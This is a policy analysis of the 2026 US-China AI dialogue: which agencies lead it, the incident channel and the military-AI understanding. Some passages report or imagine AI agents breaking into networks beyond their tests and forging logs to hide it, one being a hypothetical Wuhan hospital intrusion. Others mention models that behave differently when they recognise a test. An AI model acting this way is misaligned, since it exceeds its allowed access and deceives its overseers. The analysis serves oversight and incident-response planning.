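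Trump assigned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the talks. His department can impose sanctions, and it restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, one of the measures Xi has complained about. The June order made it one of three lead departments and required it to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. But the Asia Society analysis warns that Bessent's small staff will have trouble coordinating all the agencies that want to take part.

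Even a promise from Trump himself may not last. In January 2025 he told officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Trump's successor could revoke the June order just as quickly. A Chinese negotiator who wanted an American commitment to last beyond January 2029 would have to ask for a law or a treaty, and no executive branch official can deliver either alone.

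| Body | Powers over AI | Main limits in talks with China |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI), Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements; assesses Chinese models | Cannot stop a release; three heads between April and July 2026 |
| BIS, Commerce | Licenses chip exports; has applied export rules to a model | Not a specialist in model testing; domestic use of its powers is open to legal challenge |
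| NSA, Department of War | Decides which models are "covered"; helps run the classified benchmark | Secrecy; its director also heads Cyber Command |
| Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories | Run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Cannot share results; no named role in the June order |
| CISA, Homeland Security | Defends civilian government networks; helps design the benchmark and framework | No permanent director for nearly 22 months; staff cuts |
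| Department of War | Sets binding rules for American forces, including on autonomous weapons | Section 1201 restricts contacts with the PLA; no general power over commercial releases |
| State Department | Conducts diplomacy; other departments must consult it on international agreements | AI work split between two under secretaries; no named role in the June order |
| OSTP, White House | Advises the president; has a say in which models are covered | The Wolf Amendment requires advance certification for work with China |
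| National Cyber Director, White House | Coordinates cyber policy; has a say in which models are covered | Interim head in late November 2026; mandate centres on cyber |
| AI czar, White House | Coordinates AI policy across agencies | Role depends on the president; the holder is also the intelligence chief |
| Treasury | Leads the dialogue; imposes sanctions and restricts investment; runs the software flaw clearinghouse | Does not test models or license chips; small staff for AI |

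## The 2026 dialogue led by the US Treasury

Bessent probably came to lead the American side of the AI dialogue because he was already running the trade talks with China. His appointment affected whom Beijing could send, because a finance official's natural counterparts are finance and trade officials. In China, those officials have almost no power over AI companies.

### May to July

When the plan became public in early May, the only Chinese official linked to it was Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. His ministry is not one of China's main AI regulators, and his name does not seem to appear in later reports on the dialogue.

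Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not say what it would cover, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, together with the talks on trade and investment. He said the AI talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. Beijing did not confirm this timetable, and the first exchange took place about four months later.

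The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), issued on 17 May, opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and Xi's planned visit to Washington. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. An AI dialogue could fit into either, and the choice affects which agency should run it. Bessent grouped the dialogue with trade and investment, whereas the Chinese Foreign Ministry later described it as integral to strategic stability.

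Chinese specialists suggested several items for the agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and preferred narrow work on shared dangers, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. She also wanted the two countries to have a way to communicate about incidents, because one could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by adding other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity and warned that China would not let Washington bring it under American procedures for assessing risk.

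These were private views, though Chinese officials read the work of such people. Almost none of the proposals were matters for a finance ministry. Sun's would have needed the armed forces, and Xiao's would have needed people who test AI models.

In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, led by Bessent. Chinese ministries were still deciding who should attend. A source told Reuters that China wanted technical discussions and real engagement "rather than political talks", according to The Standard. Analysts expected Beijing to ask about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. They also expected it to ask how Washington would control the release of later models and whether the United States planned to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the first meeting to focus on basic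 terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

When Fox Business asked Bessent about the talks that week, he did not directly confirm them. He complained instead that many Chinese models carried traces of American ones, which he called unacceptable. His complaint was about intellectual property, which American trade officials had been disputing with China for decades.

### The candidates in September

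By early September, Chen (2026) had reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Vice Premier He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang might lead for China. The two governments' senior science officials, Michael Kratsios of the US and Yin Hejun of China, might also take part alongside Bessent.

He Lifeng already led China's side of the trade talks. Ding outranked him and supervises both the Chinese science ministry and the planning commission, so choosing Ding would have made it easier to involve those agencies. But it would also have paired one of China's seven top leaders with an American cabinet secretary, and Beijing tends to care about matching rank.

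Kratsios and Yin had just met at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. Kratsios called the meeting "great", while Bessent described his own exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at that week's G20 finance meeting as "limited". The contrast fits the expectation that science officials have more to say to each other about AI than finance officials do, but it is weak evidence because officials routinely call meetings great.

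By this time, the proposed American agenda had moved well beyond non-state actors. Chen's sources said Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI systems. It was also worried that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as Mythos. It planned to raise distillation too, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with an Anthropic model.

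Recent accidents had made the subject more urgent. In late August, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and forged logs to hide what they had done.

Washington suggested asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information to prevent attacks, which would have partly avoided the counterpart problem. Engineers at OpenAI and DeepSeek have the expertise that diplomats lack, and companies do not worry about protocol rank. But Chinese companies would presumably need their government's permission before telling American rivals about security failures, and American companies might need permission too. The two governments would therefore still have had to decide which agency could give it.

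Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said Beijing was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Kratsios and Yin's summit could not have eased this concern. The American hosts urged other G20 members not to create AI rules, and China signed the Carolina Principles, a statement that discourages AI-specific regulation.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly developing countries in July. Chinese officials still seem to have wanted the talks. Chen reported that they repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks in preparatory meetings and regarded the dialogue as a major result to present at the September summit.

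### New York, 20 September

AI was one subject in the eighth round of the trade talks, which He Lifeng and Bessent held in New York on Sunday 20 September, although Chen's sources had described an official discussion solely about AI. Xinhua names only one other participant, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. Its report does not mention Kratsios, Yin, Ding or any Chinese AI regulator. Some of them may have sent staff, since the report does not list everyone who attended, but neither government has said so.

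Four days later, in a statement mostly about tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) confirmed that this had been the first AI dialogue. According to Global Times, the ministry's spokesperson said the two sides had held it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and that China would stay in close contact on follow-up work through the same mechanism.

This settled who would lead for China, though perhaps only by default. He Lifeng attended as head of China's trade delegation, and Beijing does not seem to have announced that he leads the AI dialogue. If Beijing later decided that AI deserved its own talks, it could bring in Ding or somebody else without demoting He Lifeng.

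At the New York meeting, the two sides left most of the substance for later. Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

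The shortage of time is a little surprising after four months of preparation. This may be partly because Beijing spent much of the summer deciding whom to send, and then had to fit AI into a day of tariff talks a few days before a state visit.

### Two texts of one agreement

The presidents approved the dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House released its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both.

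| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Scope | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

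The texts are so similar that the two sides must have drafted them together. They differ most obviously in what they call AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government used "artificial intelligence" throughout, including in the Chinese-language list that Xinhua published.

Both sides have been fairly relaxed about terminology. When Xinhua reported the presidents' meeting in November, it used "super intelligence" for what Trump said and "artificial intelligence" for what Xi said. Most researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. An official reading the agreement literally could therefore argue that an accident with an ordinary model is not an SI incident. Nobody has suggested that either government reads it this way, and Washington now uses the term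 for all AI, but a one-line definition would still be useful.

The American text's "by" November gives Washington slightly more flexibility on timing than "in" November, since an exchange in October would have been enough. Both governments called the November exchange the "next" one, so both count New York as the first.

Both texts define the scope as risks and benefits, which could include almost anything from biological weapons to medical research, so the wording doesn't help the governments choose participants. They had a similar problem at Geneva in 2024, when each added its own subjects to a general exchange of views.

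The promised channel for incidents is more concrete, but the two governments have not decided most of its details. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the November talks would have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.

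Neither government has publicly named the agencies that will staff the dialogue or the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. This matters more for the channel, because an alert has to reach a particular person, possibly at night, while a dialogue can manage with a different delegation each time.

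The two governments also agreed to speed up their militaries' separate work on crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs but its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

It is unclear which Chinese ministry is responsible for the dialogue. MOFCOM had placed it inside the trade mechanism. But when a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, a Foreign Ministry spokesman also spoke on its behalf, calling such exchanges integral to a relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua. These roles are compatible, since a trade official may chair the talks while diplomats manage the wider relationship. Still, an American official with a technical follow-up question in October would have had to guess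 which ministry to call.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that California could start by building trust and an institutional framework. California can regulate the companies based there, but it cannot make commitments for the NSA or the armed forces.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.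 They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

This was closer to the technical discussion that Beijing had asked for in July. It also went well beyond the Treasury's expertise. An exchange on testing would need people from the Commerce Department's testing centre or the NSA, and from the Chinese regulator or the laboratories that work with it. Bessent named none of these organisations in the remarks that reporters quoted.

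Much of the rest of the speech was about commerce. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent described tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese promises to buy American soybeans and coal, and two new bodies, the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation and careful handling of differences. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that the Americans would focus on "super intelligence" in consultations with China the following week in Shenzhen, where both presidents were due at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Two days after the speech, China Daily, a state newspaper, published an editorial accusing Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced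 technology to China.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump's opening remarks dealt with Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers. The Chinese account, in *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), also covers Taiwan, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. With so many subjects in an hour, they can hardly have spent more than a few minutes on AI.

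### The understanding on military AI

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called this one of the major achievements of the trip.

Later in the interview he described it more narrowly, as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. The broad version would cover a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, and it might go further than the Pentagon's existing directive, which does not require a person to approve each strike. The narrow version would cover only the decision to start a major operation, so a drone could still choose its own targets once the operation had begun. Neither country is known to be planning to let a machine start a war, so the narrow promise would restrict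 them very little.

The Chinese account does not make clear which version the presidents had in mind. According to Xiong, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and although Xi's phrase could include them, it applies just as well to a civilian model that escapes from a laboratory.

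At least three explanations are possible. The presidents may have discussed weapons explicitly and Beijing chose not to publicise it, perhaps because it rarely discloses what its leader tells the PLA. Xi may have made only the general remark, and Bessent read a military promise into it. Or Trump may have raised the subject without Xi objecting, and each side then described the exchange differently. The public record doesn't show which is right. Beijing does not seem to have contradicted Bessent, which is weak evidence for his account.

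The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was better documented, because both governments published the same phrase. For the 2026 understanding, there is only a summary that Bessent, a finance official, gave in a television interview. He had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, so he was well placed to know what the president thought he had agreed to. But neither he nor his usual counterpart, He Lifeng, runs any armed forces. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

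The commitment would have been just as vague if Secretary Hegseth had announced it. But a defence official would have been more likely to know that "any military decisions" and "major military operation" mean different things, and reporters could have asked that official which directive would change.

### Whether the November exchange took place

There is no public sign that the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. As of the first week of December, neither government seems to have announced one or published a list of participants. On 24 November, Caixin magazine published a commentary in which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The photo caption still listed the next dialogue for November.

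Washington may count the Shenzhen meeting as the November round. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and officials could have discussed AI on the sidelines while the presidents met. Officials may also have met without publicity. Xinhua's first report gave September's New York exchange a single sentence, and outsiders learned only four days later that China regarded it as the start of a dialogue. But the November round was supposed to produce agreed definitions and a procedure for reporting incidents. Neither government has published anything of the kind, so any officials who met probably did not finish the work.

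The trade talks kept to their schedule better than the AI dialogue, which has no known working group. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was to meet soon afterwards, according to MOFCOM.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Neither side has publicly announced a date for another AI exchange, so Miami is the next obvious occasion. Both governments will also have to deal there with the tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

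### Arguments over a Treasury lead

The best argument for Bessent is his access to Trump. He told an audience in New York that the relationship between the two presidents now defined relations between the two countries, and that their leaders had never met so often in one year. With meetings this frequent, an official who can speak to the president on the plane is more useful than one who has the right title but isn't invited on the trip. He Lifeng has similar advantages in Beijing. He belongs to the Politburo and can take a proposal to Xi without passing it through several ministries.

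The two men also know each other. They had to negotiate on trade whether or not AI was on the agenda, and they speak between rounds. In a July video call, He Lifeng complained to Bessent about recent American trade curbs, Global Times reported. Adding a subject to a relationship like this is much easier than building a new one. The Geneva talks took six months to arrange after Biden and Xi agreed to them, and there was no second round. The Treasury channel took four months to reach its first exchange, and within a week the presidents had approved a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

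Connecting AI to trade might even protect the AI talks. In July Reuters reported that Washington had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid escalating tensions. An official who handles both subjects can see how a new restriction would affect the AI talks, and can argue against it or at least warn the other side. In 2014, the Justice Department's indictment of PLA officers ended the cyber talks that American diplomats were running. Some evidence suggests that the Treasury channel is sturdier. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing neither cancelled the meeting nor suspended the dialogue. That could equally be due to the presidents' interest in a friendly summit.

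The first argument against having the Treasury lead the dialogue is its small staff, which worries the Asia Society analysts. Few people there could judge whether a Chinese proposal for testing models made sense. Bessent could borrow experts from other departments, but it is not known whether he has. By November, the dialogue had not visibly reached the stage where he would need them.

Washington's decision to put its finance chief in charge also affected Beijing's choice of counterpart, making the vice premier for trade the natural Chinese lead. Ding, who coordinates AI policy, and the science ministers no longer had a visible role. The two leads are well matched in rank and in access to their top leaders, but neither supervises the people who test AI models or write the rules for them. If Trump had named his science adviser or Vice President Vance, Beijing might have answered with somebody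 closer to AI, or with a diplomat, as it did in 2024.

Trade can also crowd out AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. A negotiator with one day and a long list has good reason to spend it on soybeans, where an agreement is within reach. The New York exchange and the missing November round fit this explanation, but it is also possible that neither government was in a hurry.

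Finally, a trade negotiator has trouble keeping AI safety separate from commercial disputes. In the interview in which Bessent announced the military understanding, he discussed which Nvidia chips China could buy and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably wonder whether a question about model testing was meant to prevent accidents or to find out how far behind Chinese companies were. Putting another agency in charge would not remove this suspicion, because the Geneva delegations faced it too, although they had nothing to do with tariffs.

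The channel has produced what two presidents can agree in an hour, such as a name, a broad purpose and a promise to warn each other. Specialists have yet to work out details such as the definition of an incident or a duty officer's telephone number. Bessent and He Lifeng could correct much of this by setting up a technical working group for AI, as they have for agriculture, and letting people from the testing centres and regulators run it. The group would also give the dialogue some protection if the trade truce broke down in January, when the two leads would be busy arguing about tariffs.

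## Which agencies could carry out each proposed measure

By late November 2026, officials of one or both governments had raised four measures: alerts about serious AI incidents, exchanging methods for testing models before release, human control over nuclear and other military decisions, and cooperation against criminals and terrorists who use AI. Neither government has said which agencies would carry them out. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

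Going by the agencies' existing mandates, the work would probably fall as follows.

| Measure | Who has the knowledge | Who has the authority | Who could carry it out | Who could check it | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | US: the developer, CAISI, the NSA. China: the developer, CNCERT | US: the White House, now through Bessent. China: the Party leadership, now through He Lifeng | US: CISA. China: CNCERT, under the CAC | The receiving country, if the incident reaches its networks; otherwise nobody | A duty desk on each side and a shared definition of an incident |
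| Exchange of testing methods | US: CAISI, developers, the nuclear laboratories. China: Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT | US: the Commerce Secretary; the NSA for hacking tests. China: the CAC | US: CAISI. China: the laboratories and TC260's working group on AI safety | Each side can try a method on its own models but cannot see how the other uses it | US: power to require a test. China: a firm link between the best testers and the CAC |
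| Human control over nuclear and other military decisions | US: the Department of War. China: the PLA | US: Trump and Hegseth. China: Xi and the CMC | The armed forces | Each country's own inspectors; possibly foreign intelligence | A PLA counterpart, an agreed text and any outside check |
| Cooperation against AI-enabled crime and terrorism | US: the FBI, CISA, developers. China: the Ministry of Public Security, CNCERT, the Ministry of State Security | US: the Attorney General and the Homeland Security Secretary. China: the Minister of Public Security | The FBI and the Chinese police | Each side can see whether the other answers its requests | A current police channel, and someone who can answer for the intelligence services |

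### Alerts and testing methods

A company will usually know about an accident with its own model before any government does. The agencies matter later, when somebody has to decide whether the accident is serious enough to report. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for deciding this and no common understanding of how to respond.

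A government that receives an alert can check it against its own networks. But it has no way of knowing whether the other government has concealed an accident that stayed within its own borders, so a promise to report everything serious would rest mostly on trust.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would put off debating disclosure rules and begin with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited information about incidents of concern, including cases already in the news, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This suits the existing agencies because discussing public facts requires no new authority. It would not help much in the first hours of an accident, when nothing is public.

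The two sides' specialists are most evenly matched on testing. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting the dialogue with how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. At the Brookings event Chan attended, Sheehan suggested comparing tests for loss of control and ways to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how to build "sandboxes", or closed test environments, that models cannot escape.

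Engineers can compare methods like these without handing over a model. Full access is a much harder subject. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system itself, and officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology, according to the Asia Society analysis. Engineers in both countries could avoid this problem by running the same test on an open-weight Chinese model, which they can already download, and comparing scores.

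Tests of hacking ability would be the worst measure to start with. The NSA's threshold for a dangerous model is classified because publishing it could reveal something about how American cyber operations work.

Even a successful exchange might change little in either country. If CAISI learned a better test from the Shanghai laboratory, it could not require American companies to run it, and the CAC would require Chinese companies to run a better test only if it accepted the laboratory's advice.

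### Military decisions and crime

The PLA has people who understand commercial AI. The Asia Society analysis describes "rapid response groups" that the CMC's Science and Technology Commission has run since 2018 in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an to find civilian breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does similar work, so the two seem well matched as counterparts, although section 1201 would limit what the Americans could discuss. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed the commission's former head, Liu Guozhi, from its list of academicians, and other officers may have taken this as a reason to avoid unusual contacts with foreigners.

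A promise to keep humans involved is also hard for the other side to check, because an order given by a person can look the same as one produced by software. The promise may also not cover the more likely kind of error, in which people act on false information produced with AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a case that CNN had reported in September. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

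Humans were involved throughout, so a promise to keep them involved would not have ruled out this kind of error. A more useful commitment would cover the information that reaches commanders as well as their decisions. In the US, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to write it together. For nuclear weapons, the dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen could be a suitable place to discuss such a commitment, although Washington and Beijing would be starting almost from nothing.

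The two countries' police agencies are the obvious pair to carry out measures against crime. They worked together well on ordinary cases between 2015 and 2017. Kimmel counts threats from non-state actors among those on which the two governments' interests generally align. He proposes a working group that starts with information sharing that requires little of either government, then moves to closer cooperation.

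AI complicates the old arrangement. The best evidence of misuse is often in a developer's records of customers' requests, so investigators need the company's help. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer has no such records. Police also know little about biological or nuclear weapons. The FBI would need help from the Energy Department's laboratories, and it is unclear who would help the Chinese police.

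### A hypothetical accident in a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an American AI developer notices one morning in January 2027 that AI agents in an internal hacking test have got out of the test environment. They are inside the network of a large hospital in Wuhan, where they have stolen staff passwords and are trying to get into one machine after another. The hospital's booking system has begun to fail.

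Parts of this have already happened elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said one of its models entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed tests in which their software broke into other companies' networks.

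The developer learns of the accident first and shuts the agents down. It does not know what they changed in the hospital, and its engineers cannot check without another intrusion. The company's lawyers want to decide what to admit before anyone contacts the US government. The company also has no clear agency to call, since the FBI, CISA and the CAISI staff who test its models all have some claim to the case. These delays could easily keep the news inside the company for a day.

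CAISI's engineers can read the logs and confirm that nobody told the agents to attack a hospital. But before the White House tells Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, it also has to know whether American intelligence is in the same network. Only the NSA and the other intelligence agencies can say, and they will want to tell as few people as possible. If they do have an operation there, officials must choose between saying nothing and giving Beijing an assurance that is only partly true.

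No published rule specifies who may send the alert. The developer could write directly to the hospital, which would be quickest, but a message from a foreign company that has been inside the hospital's computers might look like blackmail. Bessent leads the dialogue, so the official alert would probably come from him after the NSC staff had cleared the text. Jay Clayton, the White House AI czar, is another possible sender, but he also heads American intelligence, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to believe his assurance that the intrusion was not espionage. The logs may also contain details of how the model works, in which case BIS would have to confirm quickly that sending them to China does not break export rules.

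By now it is noon in Washington and one in the morning in Beijing. Bessent's staff would most likely try He Lifeng's office or MOFCOM, whose duty officer is unlikely to know anything about AI agents. The Foreign Ministry might not know where to send them. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the AI dialogue would first meet. She suggested asking the Chinese department in charge but did not name it, according to the Beijing Daily. The police hotline from 2016 would reach a more useful ministry, but it may no longer be staffed. CNCERT has the right technical staff but may need the CAC's permission to reply to a foreign government.

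Once the message arrives, the Chinese side has everyone it needs to respond. The hospital's technicians can disconnect the affected machines, CNCERT can tell them what to look for, and the police can secure the evidence. They mainly need a short list from the developer with the times, addresses, stolen accounts and any programs the agents left behind.

The worst outcome is more likely if the hospital discovers the intruders before the alert arrives. A fast, skilful intrusion from American IP addresses looks like the work of an American intelligence agency. The hospital calls the police, the Ministry of State Security joins the investigation, and the Party leadership receives a report of a foreign attack. When Bessent's message arrives several hours later, it looks like a cover story. Some large Chinese hospitals belong to the PLA. If this is one of them, investigators might report an attack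 on a military network to the CMC, which is not known to be involved in the AI channel.

Beijing could ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory whether the logs look like those of a runaway model. But the Asia Society analysts find no sign that China's technical institutions have the relationship with police channels needed for sensitive joint work. The scientists best able to confirm the American account might therefore never see the evidence from the hospital.

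Most of the delay in this case comes from officials waiting until they can explain what happened. A better procedure would let a duty officer send the bare facts immediately, with a warning that some may be wrong. This would produce false alarms, and the two leaders would have to approve the procedure beforehand.

### Pairing agencies by topic

Sheehan proposes a single Chinese delegation with a different agency for each topic. With Bessent leading for Washington, Sheehan sees He Lifeng as the logical counterpart. He considers the NDRC a good choice to lead the delegation because it coordinates AI policy and has close ties to He Lifeng. The CAC would handle testing and technical standards, possibly as head of a working group. MOST would discuss the direction of the science, and MIIT would discuss the uses of AI in industry. The Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission would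 handle international governance. If the NDRC did not lead, Sheehan would expect the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control to do so.

His pairings fit the testing measure well. They could also cover alerts, because CNCERT works under the CAC. They are less useful for military AI, which none of these bodies controls.

Sheehan himself raises the main objection, that Washington cannot choose Beijing's delegates. The same is true of Beijing, and each government may prefer a delegate who can't promise much. But each can influence the other's choice through the people it sends. A Chinese trade official would look out of place in a testing group headed by CAISI's director, whereas one looked natural after Bessent's appointment.

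The paired agencies also need less authority than they seem to. Sheehan expects the most important measures to be domestic ones that each country takes for its own reasons, while the two countries use the dialogue to share practices and warn each other of new risks. If so, a CAC official who can explain a test would be useful even without the authority to sign an agreement.

### Layers of talks

The Asia Society analysts expect a flexible set of channels to develop over at least one to two years, rather than a single treaty. Expert bodies would compare evaluations under the oversight of national security and diplomatic officials. The two governments would add narrow confidence-building measures on risks that both already recognise, starting with the misuse of AI in cyber attacks and biology. In the most optimistic case, the measures would extend to loss of control and to AI systems that improve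 themselves.

The analysts also want a way for companies and outside safety groups to contribute. They hope the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of institutions with real powers, which would give CAISI a clearer counterpart.

This design lets engineers from both countries talk to each other while officials with political power supervise them. But someone still has to connect the engineers with the officials, and the officials can stop the technical talks at any time, as Beijing did with the maritime safety talks in 2022.

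The analysts name cybersecurity as a starting point for talks but call it particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the theft of intellectual property. The people who know most about AI hacking work for the NSA, the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. Without them, the delegates may be unable to say anything useful about the subject, but if they attend, even their questions may reveal what they have seen in the other side's networks.

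The two governments could keep these agencies out of the meetings but let them clear what the delegates say. That would be slow but would work for scheduled meetings on testing. Biology may be an easier first topic, since neither government wants terrorists to learn how to make a pathogen. However, some of the test questions would be dangerous to share.

### Contact points and standing groups

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line for urgent notifications, so that American officials can quickly reach Chinese counterparts with technical knowledge. It finds that existing channels are inadequate in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. An article in Lawfare suggests such a line could build on the leaders' hotline of 1998 and the defence telephone link of 2008.

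A separate hotline seems better for civilian accidents, such as one at a hospital, because using the defence link would make them look military. CISA in the US and CNCERT in China would be sensible agencies to staff it. However, no agreement can make an official answer the call or ensure that whoever answers has anything to say. The receiving side may also suspect that the caller is lying, and will sometimes be right.

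In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren favour a standing group modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement. In their reading of the record, Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A standing group could write the definitions and contact lists that a telephone line needs, and its members would already know each other when an accident happened.

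*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, warns that such talks could drift toward enforceable limits on American companies. It cites the naval treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that began as talks. The US-China maritime agreement is a closer comparison, and it has not limited either navy in more than 25 years. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said in Shenzhen he would not allow strong regulation of AI, so this drift seems unlikely while he is president.

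Another objection is that an AI group might meet every year and still be unavailable in the week when somebody needed it. The maritime talks survived because they avoided the disputes that mattered most, and China still cancelled them when relations were at their worst. The duty desks should therefore operate independently of the group's meetings and stay open when the governments suspend everything else.

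### A new body on each side

Each government could instead create an agency that both tests advanced models and has authority over them. The Asia Society analysts think both countries will probably need new mechanisms. They compare the present with the early nuclear age, which eventually led the US to create the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

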